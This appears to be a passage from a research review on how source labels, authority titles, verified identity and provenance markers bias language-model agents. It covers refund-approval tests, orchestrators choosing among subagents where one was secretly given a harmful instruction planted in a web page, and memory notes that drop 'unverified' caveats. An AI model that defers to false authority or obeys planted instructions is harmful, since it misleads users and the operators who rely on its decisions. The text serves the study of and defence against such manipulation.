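The number ν allows for ties, in which the agent chose both items or neither. If β is 0.5 and ν is 2, for example, the score is about 0.12, so the agent is expected to choose that source's items 12 percentage points more often than an average source's.

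All 12 models favoured some sources and avoided others in every domain. Across the 12 most common sources, 110 of the 144 model-source pairs showed a statistically significant preference, with median scores of +15 points for favoured sources and −18 for avoided ones. The models largely agreed on which sources to favour and which to avoid. All of them favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

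Song and colleagues then paired items so that the better one met every requirement the other met, plus one more. They counted the cases in which the agent chose exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured source and the better item from an avoided one, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time at the median. When the sources were reversed, it did so 2% of the time. When both sources were neutral, it did so 19% of the time, which is a rough estimate of how often agents make this mistake without a strong source preference.

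The name may not explain the whole gap between 68% and 2%. Items from different sites also differ in ways that the list of requirements doesn't cover, such as how clearly the snippet describes the product. Two further tests isolated the effect of the name.

In the first, Song and colleagues hid all source names and web addresses in the same lists, then restored them. Restoring them raised favoured sources' scores by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sources by 5.9. In nine of 11 models, the web address alone produced over 80% of the change. These shifts are much smaller than the typical scores of +15 and −18, so the visible name probably explains only part of the preference in live search.

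The second test paired equally good items from favoured and avoided sources, then swapped their source labels while leaving titles and content unchanged. The same item did better under the favoured label in every model and domain. In shopping, the advantage ranged from 19.2 points for GPT-5.4 nano to 64.7 for Llama 4 Maverick. It was smaller for scholarly papers (8.8 to 21.4 points) and for accommodation (2.5 to 24.1 points), where three of the 12 results were not statistically significant.

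The source's name alone changes which of two equally good items an agent picks, and agents often pick a worse item from a favoured source. The name probably causes some of those worse choices, but the relabelling test used only equally good items. A direct test would swap the labels on a better and a worse item.

### Endorsements from people with titles

A title such as "professor" implies that the person should know the answer. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested how much weight models give to such titles. They added one line to exam questions in algebra, law and medicine, saying that a person with a given title endorsed a particular answer. The titles reflected four levels of expertise in each field, and the endorsed answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

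The effect generally grew with the title. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the larger model's reasoning) gives a clear example. It answered 54.3% of the questions in one medical set correctly without any endorsement, and its accuracy then changed as follows:

| Person endorsing the answer | Change when the endorsed answer is right | Change when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
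| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

The model also became more confident overall when the physician endorsed a wrong answer, and less accurate when a student endorsed the right one. Two of Google's Gemma models also lost 8 to 9 points on these questions when a first-year student endorsed the right answer, as if the student's opinion counted against that answer.

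Some results suggest that adding any such line affects a model's answers, whatever the title. Qwen2.5-14B became 18.1 points more accurate on the same medical set when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. Comparisons between titles are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the unendorsed baseline. Mammen and colleagues report that models built for reasoning were about as susceptible as the others. But they took each answer from the probabilities of the option letters, without having the model write anything, so the test didn't measure how reasoning models answer after working through the problem. The 11 models they tested had at most 32 billion parameters.

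A label can have a similar effect without naming a profession. In Kumar's *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a single note from a "verified source" endorsing a wrong answer changed between 45% and 88% of previously correct answers in seven of eight models. The more authoritative the note sounded, the more often the models complied. Kumar also found that deferring to a source is partly separate from sycophancy, the fault of agreeing too readily with the user. Training a model to disagree with its users may therefore leave its deference to named sources largely intact.

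Titles and claims of expertise sometimes have little effect. Schuster and colleagues found that giving a private individual an academic title had only a weak effect in their tests with invented facts. Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how users described their own expertise and found that this changed the rate of sycophancy by no more than 4.4%.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, suggest three reasons for the difference from Wang's result. Wang's descriptions referred to general competence, such as being able to work independently, rather than recognised professional roles. The expertise was often irrelevant to the question. Users were also describing themselves, which a model might discount. The irrelevance of the expertise may also explain why academic titles have a weak effect on whether models accept invented facts,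 since a doctorate gives no special knowledge of where a fictional company has its headquarters. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has yet varied the three factors separately.

### What happens inside small models

Joswin and colleagues looked for where inside a model a wrong endorsement takes effect. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on medical questions. On questions that each model had answered correctly without a hint, a wrong hint from a physician reduced accuracy to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma. The same wrong answer from a first-year student reduced accuracy much less.

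A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped at any layer. When a question included a physician's wrong hint, these estimates were much the same as without a hint until layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. At that layer, the probability of the right answer collapsed and that of the hinted answer jumped.

They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the right answer from the model's internal activity when there was no hint. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes were over 90% accurate before this layer but only about 5% accurate after it, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On questions where the hint did not change the answer, the probes kept working.

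Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the right answer. "Displaces" seems safer, because the probes were trained only on how the model represents answers without a hint and might miss the same knowledge in another form. In one of their examples, Gemma reasons correctly that a diabetic patient will have low bicarbonate, then picks the physician's option, which lists it as high, so the medical knowledge was evidently still available. Either way, the finding matters for agents because asking a model to explain its reasoning may not reveal or prevent the error.

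### Nationality and other labels

Some labels give no information about expertise. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, including no stated source, "a person", "a person from China" and another language model, which produced 192,000 ratings. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a Mistral model, all since superseded.

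With no source named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, had the largest drop, 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. On that subject, Grok 2's agreement dropped by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 wasn't statistically significant.

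The effect of a source's nationality varied by topic and model. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person and slightly less with those attributed to an American. On healthcare, the American label lowered agreement, most of all in Grok 2. In one case, Grok's agreement with a statement supporting universal public healthcare was 95% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". Labelling the source as a language model instead of a person changed agreement by less than one point on average.

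Germani and Spitale argue that the models expect people to share their government's position and rate statements lower when they don't fit that expectation. DeepSeek's explanations support this. The model rejected a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence partly because a Chinese person would be expected to oppose it. That might be a reason to doubt that a Chinese person wrote the statement, but not to disagree with it. An agent that confuses the two could reject a sound report because it came from an unexpected source.

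### When deference to a reputable source is reasonable

People also rely on reputation, often rightly. A civil registry is probably a better source for a date of birth than an anonymous account. Khan and colleagues accept that source preferences could help users find high-quality material. Song and colleagues found that sources whose items met users' requirements well tended to receive higher preference scores.

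The figures for the small DeepSeek model allow a rough test of whether deference pays. With a physician's endorsement, it was right 92.4% of the time if the physician was right and 18.7% of the time if the physician was wrong. If physicians are right with probability p, and their mistakes fall evenly across the questions, then:

accuracy = 92.4% × p + 18.7% × (1 − p)

This equals the model's unaided 54.3% when p is about 48%. With physicians who are right 80% of the time, the model would reach about 78%, much better than if it ignored them.

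But the model receives only the words "board-certified physician". If an attacker writes half of the endorsements and always backs a wrong answer, only 40% of endorsements are right, and the model's accuracy falls to about 48%, lower than if it had ignored them all. Deferring to titles can thus be reasonable or harmful depending on how common false attributions are, which can't be determined from the title.

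Mammen and colleagues tested both right and wrong endorsements, which makes this calculation possible. Kumar and Joswin and colleagues report the effect of wrong endorsements. Their results show how easily a source can lead a model away from a correct answer, but not whether deference lowers accuracy overall. The tests with invented facts or identical stories can't show any loss of accuracy, since neither option is better.

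The search experiments fall in between. An agent that chooses a lesser item fails to give the user something they asked for. It might still have a reason, since a shop's name can be evidence about delivery or returns that the snippet doesn't mention. That defence is weaker for scholarly papers, and it doesn't easily explain why lesser items were chosen 68% of the time in one direction and 2% in the other. The nationality results are the hardest to defend, because the raters were meant to assess a statement whose content hadn't changed.

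### What strengthens and weakens source preference

Training can create a source preference even when nobody intends to reward one. Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, always rewarding them for choosing the product that better met the request. Each product carried the name of an invented shop. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. When its name was on the better product in only 20% of the pairs, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. When the split was even, they chose it close to 50% of the time.

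During training, the shop's name was real evidence of quality because it appeared on better products four times as often as on worse ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. The models learned this and kept using the name when the products themselves gave no reason to choose one shop over the other. The models may have learned similar associations with real shops in their original training, but this experiment shows only that this is possible.

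The same method can also reduce a model's preference for a source. Before extra training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose Amazon 50% to 52% of the time. This is the most complete remedy in these studies, but it requires retraining the model on examples balanced for each source that matters.

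During use, agents seem to rely on names most when facts are missing. When a request set a price limit but the listing gave no price, some agents justified choosing a favoured shop by reasoning that it is usually cheap. Song and colleagues tried three remedies separately on five models. They added the same acceptable price to both listings, told the model that the source had no relation to the price (a general instruction), or told it that the less favoured shop usually sells at low prices (a counter-instruction). The table shows how often each model chose the favoured shop's item, where 50% would mean no preference.

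| Model | No remedy | Same price added | General instruction | Counter-instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Supplying the price helped every model, but only slightly for three of them. The general instruction did almost nothing. The counter-instruction worked better, but it replaces one assumption about a shop with another that may be false. It also requires the operator to know in advance which shop the model disfavours. Every model still clearly favoured the same shop, except GPT-5.4 nano under the counter-instruction.

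Khan and colleagues also found that, with news articles, telling models not to favour any outlet did little and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist ones. But instructions to pursue a particular goal did work. When told to prioritise price among Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. An operator who wants an agent to check refund claims may therefore get better results by telling it what to look for, such as a matching payment record, than by telling it to ignore who sent the claim.

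Researchers can also intervene in a model's internal activity. Mammen and colleagues computed the average difference between how a model represents text in an expert's style and in a novice's, then subtracted it while the model answered. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, this brought accuracy back towards its level without hints. Kumar removed a similar "source" component, which reduced compliance with sources by 65 to 80 points in three families of open-weight models.

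Joswin and colleagues measured how a physician's hint changed a model's internal activity on each question, then added that change when the model answered the same question without the hint. This flipped 63% to 82% of the answers. Adding the average change over all questions flipped at most 7%, hardly more than a random change did. They conclude that simple corrections of this kind won't work, because the effect of authority is tied to each question. That conclusion looks too strong given the two positive results, since removing an average component could still weaken deference even if adding one isn't enough to cause it. All of these methods need access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

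## Whether verified identity helps agents tell true claims from false ones

A verified identity should count for more than a source name typed into a message, because software has checked it. But if agent B pays more refunds once it sees that agent A's identity is verified, B may have become better at telling true claims from false ones, or only more willing to pay.

### One message in two worlds

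Zhu and colleagues' paired tasks, described earlier, can distinguish between these possibilities. The agent sees the same text in a true world, where the hidden ledger supports the claim, and in a false world, where the ledger contradicts it. In each world, it can request the reimbursement, take a safer step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

The experimenters then count requests in each world separately:

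false-state rate = share of false-world trials in which the agent requests the action

true-state rate = share of true-world trials in which the agent requests the action

gap = true-state rate − false-state rate

The gap measures discrimination, and it is zero for an agent that pays every claim or none.

In an invented case, 100 refund claims are each run in both the true world and the false world. When the messages are unsigned, B requests 30 refunds in each world. When each message carries the line "sender verified", B requests 70 in each. The line raises both rates by 40 points, so the gap between them stays at zero. B makes 100 correct decisions out of 200 without the line (30 justified refunds and 70 justified refusals) and 100 with it (70 and 30). At 120 dollars a refund, its unjustified payments grow from 3,600 to 8,400 dollars. If the line had helped B tell true claims from false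 ones, the rates would have differed, for example 70 refunds in the true world and 10 in the false one.

### Signed delegation

In the first of two such studies, Zhu and colleagues used 24 tasks and 1,008 calls to compare unsigned claims with claims that came with a signed delegation. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super passed the study's validity checks. Signed delegation raised Claude's false-state rate by 33.3 to 41.7 points, depending on the signing arrangement, and Nemotron's by 33.3 to 37.5 points. The true-state rates rose by similar amounts, and the gap stayed within 4.2 points of zero.

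The agent sees identical text in both worlds, so any gap must come from chance variation in how a model answers the same prompt. A difference of 4.2 points is also just one task out of 24. Both models therefore behaved much like B in the invented case.

The study can't show that verified identity caused the increase, because the signed claims, unlike the unsigned ones, both authenticated the sender and gave it delegated authority. A model that responded only to the delegation would have produced the same figures. That would even be sensible, since delegation, unlike identity alone, bears on whether the agent should act.

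### Five kinds of added information

Zhu and colleagues ran a second study without delegated authority, using 60 new tasks and 1,800 calls. They tested Claude, Nemotron and Llama 4 Maverick, adding one of five kinds of text to the same claim. None of the added text authorized the action. Each cell below gives the false-state rate followed by the true-state rate.

| Text added to the claim | Claude | Nemotron | Llama |
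|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, unsigned | 0% / 0% | 50.0% / 56.7% | 98.3% / 95.0% |
| Unsupported authority wording | 0% / 0% | 50.0% / 46.7% | 98.3% / 98.3% |
| Verified identity | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98.3% / 98.3% |
| Out-of-date or out-of-scope provenance | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 46.7% / 48.3% |
| Metadata meant to be inert | 0% / 0% | 83.3% / 83.3% | 95.0% / 98.3% |

A verified identity didn't raise the false-state rate in any model. Llama's rate could hardly rise because it already requested the action almost every time. Claude's rate could have risen a lot, but Claude never requested the action, which prevented every unjustified reimbursement and also every justified one. Its large response to signed delegation in the earlier study suggests that it required authority rather than proof of identity. That would be the right distinction, but the two studies used different tasks, so the comparison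 is only suggestive.

Nemotron stopped acting altogether when the message carried a verified identity. Its false-state rate fell from 50% to 0% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 36.7 to 63.3 points), but its true-state rate also fell, by 56.7 points, so the lower false-state rate doesn't show that it got better at telling true claims from false ones. Perhaps a line stating who sent the claim made it more obvious that no approval came with it, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

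The inert metadata makes Nemotron's results even harder to interpret. It matched the format of the other additions but conferred no authority, and was meant to show the effect of merely making a message longer and more official-looking. Adding it raised Nemotron's false-state rate by 33.3 points. In the first study, signed delegation had raised the rate by about as much, so some of that increase may also have come from the message's format. For the same reason, the fall to 0% may not be a response to identity itself.

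Llama reacted clearly only to provenance that was out of date or out of scope, which roughly halved its requests in both worlds. Yet in the test of defective proofs described earlier, reusing an out-of-date proof lowered Llama's requests by only 3.3 points. A model that responds to an old credential in one task may therefore not do so in another.

### What identical messages can measure

No reader could tell the paired messages apart, so these results measure only how much a model relies on a signal. Whether that reliance helps also depends on how much more often real verified senders tell the truth than unverified ones.

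Some simple algebra shows how the two fit together. Let *s*<sub>T</sub> be the share of true claims that come with a verified identity and *s*<sub>F</sub> the share of false claims that do. Let *r*<sub>1</sub> be how often the agent acts on a claim with a verified identity and *r*<sub>0</sub> how often it acts on one without. Then:

true-state rate = *s*<sub>T</sub> × *r*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *s*<sub>T</sub>) × *r*<sub>0</sub>

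false-state rate = *s*<sub>F</sub> × *r*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *s*<sub>F</sub>) × *r*<sub>0</sub>

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

gap = (*s*<sub>T</sub> − *s*<sub>F</sub>) × (*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub>)

The first factor is how much more often the signal accompanies true claims than false ones, and the second is how much the agent relies on the signal. In the paired worlds the first factor is zero, so the gap is zero no matter how much the agent relies on the signal.

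Suppose 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones in a company come from verified senders, so the first factor is 40 points. If B acts on 70% of verified claims and 30% of unverified ones, its gap is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 points, and verified identity has made it more accurate. Llama, which treated both kinds almost identically, would gain less than one point. Nemotron would do worse than if nobody had verified anything. It acted on about 53% of unsigned claims (averaging the two worlds) and on none with a verified identity, so its gap would be about −21 points, meaning it would act on false claims more often than true ones.

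These figures hold only if verified and unverified claims are otherwise alike and the models respond to the signal as they did in the laboratory. They still show how an informative signal can fail to help if the agent doesn't respond to it in the right direction.

### Marking the same statement as trusted or untrusted

In other experiments, the agent has enough information to find the right answer, so researchers can see whether a signal helps or hurts. For *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks in which an agent chooses its next tool call. They add a statement to the prompt that either supports the right action or competes with it. In one task, where a customer wants to exchange an item, the supporting statement says that the customer requests an exchange, and the competing one says to cancel the order and not exchange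 anything. The researchers label the statement either trusted and current or untrusted and external, without changing its wording or position. The prompt also includes a policy explaining which sources the agent may rely on.

The marker shows whether a source is permitted to influence a decision, not whether its claims are true. A note from an outside source may be accurate and still not be allowed to determine who receives an e-mail. A source can also be permitted to influence one part of a decision but not another, so Liao and colleagues check the choice of tool and each of its settings separately.

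Averaged over five open-weight models, the error rates were:

| Statement added to the prompt | Errors |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Supports the right action, marked trusted | 5.7% |
| Supports the right action, marked untrusted | 6.0% |
| Competes with it, marked trusted | 12.2% |
| Competes with it, marked untrusted | 9.5% |

A competing statement did about half as much damage when marked untrusted as when marked trusted. Changing the marker altered the chosen action in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. With a competing statement, switching the marker from trusted to untrusted changed 4.0% of choices from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

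So on average the models responded to the marker in the right direction, which Nemotron did not do with a verified identity. But the scoring somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because it treated the same action as correct even when a trusted source contradicted it. A model that followed the trusted source was therefore marked wrong, although the policy arguably allowed it to do so.

The average also combines models that responded very differently. Llama 3.3 70B made errors in 14.7% of cases when the competing statement was marked trusted and 7.4% when it was marked untrusted, close to its 6.1% with no added statement. Qwen3-30B made errors in 2.0% of cases with no added statement, 6.3% with a trusted one and 6.0% with an untrusted one, so the competing statement roughly tripled its errors regardless of the marker.

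The written policy seems to have made the models more careful in general, rather than teaching them to filter by source. When Liao and colleagues removed it, errors under an untrusted competitor rose from 9.5% to 14.9%, but errors under a trusted competitor also rose, from 12.2% to 15.9%, and the models' sensitivity to the marker barely changed. Mistral's model improved the most with the policy, with its errors under an untrusted competitor falling from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not improve.

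A model can act correctly and still depend on the wrong source. In one baggage task, the current user authorizes two bags, while an old stored preference is for four. Qwen3-4B correctly answered two. When the researchers removed the current authorization, it answered four, and when they removed the old preference as well, it went back to two. This pattern, where the error appears only if the unauthorized material stays in the prompt, occurred in 2.4% of comparisons. The tasks deliberately mix good and bad context, so none of these rates estimates how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The marker was also only a line of text, so the experiment doesn't test whether models keep track of which tool or memory store their information actually came from.

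### Credentials attached to wrong answers

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight models on questions with one correct answer, including line-length comparisons, science questions and logic puzzles. They showed each model the same wrong answer from seven peers and measured conformity, the share of trials in which the model abandoned its own answer for theirs.

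Conformity was 13.3% when the peers had no label, 19.6% when they were labeled "safety-aligned", and 6.2% when they were labeled as not safety-aligned. This is a clearer case of harm than the paired worlds, because the model could have answered correctly by ignoring the peers. A "safety-aligned" label is also weak evidence that a model can solve a logic puzzle.

The fall to 6.2% is not evidence of better judgment, because the peers were always wrong and anything that made a model less trusting would have reduced its errors. Conformity dropped even further, to 4.2%, when Soffer and colleagues used a meaningless label, telling a model that it belonged to Group Blue and that the peers belonged to Group Green. If the Green peers had been right, the same distrust could have led the model to reject correct answers. A test that also included correct majorities would supply the missing true-state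 rate.

Other identity labels had smaller effects. Across three ways of dividing the peers into groups (by colour, by model family, and into AI and human), conformity rose to 16.7% when the peers shared the model's group and fell to 7.6% when they didn't. Human peers were an exception, and models followed them about as often as unlabelled peers. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may reward deference to people, or that models may assume unlabelled participants in a study are human.

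These models answered without reasoning first. When they reasoned step by step, conformity to unlabelled peers halved to 6.7%, and most effects of group membership became too small to distinguish from chance. This is encouraging for agents that reason before acting, but Soffer and colleagues also cite work by Qu and colleagues in which reasoning made models less willing to accept a correct consensus.

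### Role names in discussions

An agent's name can also signal authority to other agents. Developers often assign roles such as "expert" or "supervisor" to agents that work together, and *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how such names affect a 12-turn conversation. Two agents discussed which of two pieces of writing was better. One agent was always called General Public, and the other had one of nine titles. Three titles suggested formal position (judge, foreman, management), three personal respect (supervisor, leader, mentor) and three expertise (specialist, expert, attorney). The models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, both well behind the leading models of 2026.

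Choi and colleagues deliberately chose a task with no definite right answer, so that agents couldn't agree merely because both had found the right one. Like the paired worlds, their experiment can measure influence but not accuracy. They recorded how often General Public's verdict matched the first verdict of the agent with the title, before and after the two talked.

Agreement usually rose by the fourth turn and then changed little. With DeepSeek R1, agreement reached 100% for all three expert titles on one of the two sets of texts. Choi and colleagues conclude that expertise and personal respect influence agreement more than formal position does. Their figures support this for GPT-4o, but not well for DeepSeek R1. With GPT-4o, agreement on one set rose by about 2 points for the formal titles and about 8 for each of the other groups. With DeepSeek R1, it rose by 10 to 11 points for the formal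 titles and 8 to 12 for the others.

Any two agents may converge as they talk, so rising agreement doesn't prove that one is deferring to the other. A second experiment helps separate the two explanations. Choi and colleagues took conversations between two agents that were both called General Public and changed only the second agent's name, leaving the discussion itself unchanged. GPT-4o's second agent was less likely to agree with its partner when it had a title. On one set of texts, it matched the first agent's opening verdict 91.3% of the time when both kept the ordinary name, and 53.8% of the time when it was renamed "Judge".

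Choi and colleagues therefore explain authority as the combined effect of an agent called Expert holding its position and an agent with an ordinary name giving way. The titled agent also has to take a position to have this influence. When GPT-4o's titled agent rated the two texts as equal, the agent called General Public rarely ended up agreeing.

This differs from the five-cue study, where unsupported authority wording left the false-state rate unchanged in all three models. The difference could have several causes. The wording in that study described the source of a claim, while a role name also changes how the agent holding it behaves. Judging prose leaves more room for influence than deciding whether to pay out money. The models were also different, and two of the three in the five-cue study had false-state rates that stayed near 0% or 100%. Neither experiment gives reason to believe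 that an agent with an impressive name is right more often.

### Proving that an identity is genuine

The experiments so far measured requests, answers and opinions. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, checked the state of the computer after the agents had finished. In their tests, an orchestrator (an agent that hands out work to others) chooses among four subagents and sees a label for each, such as which model it runs on or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. One subagent has secretly received a risky goal, such as following a harmful instruction planted in a web page, while the other three work for the user.

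The experiment used MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator and compared three conditions: ordinary labels, hidden labels, and labels with an attestation that they were genuine. Each condition was run in three harnesses, the programs that run the agents and pass messages between them. A language model scored the harm left at the end, with higher scores meaning more harm.

| Harness | Ordinary labels | Hidden labels | Attested labels |
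|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 |

Harm was highest with attested labels in every harness. Mao and colleagues explain that attestation keeps the label and makes it more credible. This fits the experiment well, because a truthful label identifies the model but not the goal it was given. The orchestrator may treat a correct identification as assurance that the model's advice is safe.

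The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because it comes from one orchestrator and the increase in OpenClaw is only 0.2 points. Mao and colleagues also scored seven other kinds of failure, such as missing a risk or checking too late. In Pi, attestation improved six of the seven and left the other unchanged. Across all three harnesses it improved 11 of 24 scores, so it's hard to call attestation harmful overall.

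Hiding the labels was the most consistent remedy tested, improving 20 of the 24. But final harm, the score an operator would probably care about most, rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Hiding the labels also doesn't give the orchestrator any new evidence about which subagent is right.

The source of a correction also mattered. Mao and colleagues tested orchestrators in cases where all four subagents had replied and one contradicted the risky advice. The orchestrators still preferred that advice in 24.0% of cases when the correction came from their own model family, and in 3.3% when it came from another. Soffer and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When one peer from another group gave the correct answer against a wrong majority from the model's own group, conformity to the majority rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. That peer contributed only an answer to a test question, whereas a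 subagent can report what it found in the files. An outsider may be more persuasive when it brings evidence the orchestrator can inspect, but neither experiment varied evidence and identity separately.

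## How verification status is lost when messages are summarised and stored

In most of the experiments so far, the deciding agent saw each trust signal exactly as the researchers wrote it. In a working system, an agent often reads a summary of a message instead, or a note that a memory program stored days earlier. Summarising or storing a message can keep a claim but drop its verification status, the record of whether anyone has checked it.

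Suppose A sends this message: "The customer says Alice approved a 120-dollar refund on order 81. Nobody has checked this." A summarising agent shortens it, a memory program shortens the summary, and a week later B reads the stored note before deciding whether to pay. The note could take three forms:

| Outcome | What the stored note says | What B can tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Status kept and attached | "Customer says Alice approved order 81 refund, not checked" | The approval is still only a claim |
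| Caveat kept but detached | "Alice approved order 81 refund. Parcel reported missing. Confirmation not available." | Something lacks confirmation, but not clearly the approval |
| Status gone | "Alice approved order 81 refund" | Nothing about whether anyone checked |

B can tell from the first note that it should ask Alice. The third note could be identical to the one the memory program would have stored if someone had confirmed the approval, so B can't tell from it whether anyone did, however well it reasons.

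*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) expresses this limit with a standard result from information theory, the data processing inequality:

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here X is the original text, Z is the stored version, Y is the answer to some later question, and I measures how much information one gives about another. If half of all approvals are verified and every original message includes its approval's verification status, the message carries one bit of information about that status, while stored notes that always omit it carry none. B could still check the original message if someone kept it, but the memory program has to select what to cut before B's question is known.

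### How often summaries and notes lose the status

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured these losses in 60 summaries and 250 memory notes that small open-weight models wrote from claims explicitly marked as unverified. Nobody tried to mislead the models. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then labelled each output without knowing which model had written it. They recorded whether the output preserved the unverified status, weakened it (for example, to a bare attribution), lost it, or left out the claim itself. Their labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 for summaries and 0.87 for notes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

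The summaries lost the verification status in 10% to 13% of cases, depending on the annotator, while the memory notes lost it in 36% to 90%, depending on the model that wrote them.

| Model | Summaries that lost the status | Memory notes that lost it | Notes that lost or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 12 | 36% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Not tested | 44% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 12 | 60% | 84% |
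| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 to 7 of 12 | 66% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 of 12 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 12 | 90% | 90% |

Llama kept the verification status in all 12 of its summaries but lost it in 90% of the notes it wrote to memory, so an operator can't infer how well a model will write memory notes from how well it summarises. Nearly all the losses in summaries came from the smallest model. All these models are far less capable than the leading ones of 2026, which may keep the status more often.

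The measured loss rate also depends on the counting method. The literal marker was missing from 60% to 100% of the notes, but some of those notes gave the same warning in other words. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, labelled 75% of the 60 summaries as losses, about six times the rate from the two stronger models. When Hu used two small Qwen models to label the memory notes, one labelled 163 of them as lost and the other labelled none. No person labelled the outputs, so the published rates come from the labels of two language models.

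These rates determine how strongly B should treat a missing warning as evidence that an approval was verified. Suppose half of all approvals are verified, every approval reaches the note, and verified ones never gain a warning. If the memory program drops the warning from 10% of unverified approvals, an approval without a warning has a 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%, chance of being verified. If it drops 90%, as Llama did, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%, only slightly above the 50% B would assume without checking for a warning.

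In Hu's tests, models that had heeded the warning approved far more risky actions once it was gone, and more legitimate ones too.

Hu found that three models were less cautious when a note said only that the requester had reported a claim than when the claim was marked as unverified. Attribution alone preserved about three quarters of the label's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, half in Qwen2.5-7B and an eighth in Qwen2.5-14B. This makes sense because "the customer says" tells B where a claim came from, but not whether anyone has checked it.

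### Why shortening a message removes its caveats

Developers judge a memory program on how little text it stores, how fast it runs and how well it retrieves answers. Kwon (2026) observes in *Explicit, Not Longer* that all three criteria reward dropping words that don't carry the answer, such as hedges, attributions and dates. If someone asks "Did Alice approve the refund?", a note without a caveat even looks like the better answer.

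Kwon found in earlier work that the loss depends on the kind of text. Later readers most need to know how well supported a claim is when it comes from hearsay, but 55% of stored claims drawn from conversational hearsay lost the wording that showed this, compared with 7% of those drawn from business e-mail.

Repeated summarising can make the problem worse. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes rolling summaries, in which a model periodically condenses older history to make room for new text. After enough passes, the agent has only a generic version of events that fails on unusual cases. The summarising model also makes mistakes, and *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out that any such error becomes a permanent part of the stored memory. If the original is gone, the next summariser cannot use it to correct the error.

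The amount of shortening is therefore a poor guide to what survives. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) measures it with a compression ratio:

compression ratio = 1 − (length of handoff / length of original)

A 400-token conversation that becomes a 100-token handoff has a ratio of 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the tokens were removed. The study separately scores how well the handoff keeps facts needed for the task, such as times and owners, and markers that limit how the recipient may use the information. It argues that the ratio doesn't predict the two scores equally well, so a handoff could keep the order number, the amount and Alice's name but omit that the approval was unconfirmed.

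### When a model's guess returns as a tool result

A claim can also gain status it never earned. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, define semantic laundering by four conditions:

1. A claim starts with weak support.
2. It passes through a boundary, such as a tool, an interface or another model.
3. The system treats what comes out as strongly supported.
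4. Nothing in between added a new observation or a valid inference.

Suppose B guesses that the refund request for order 81 is genuine and calls a tool named "refund expert" to make sure. The tool is a wrapper around a second language model, which can't see the payment records. It reads B's description of the case and replies, "The request appears genuine." The software running B files this reply as a tool result, as it would a row from the order database. B then cites the tool result as its reason to pay, so the record shows a decision backed by a tool even though neither model has looked at any new evidence.

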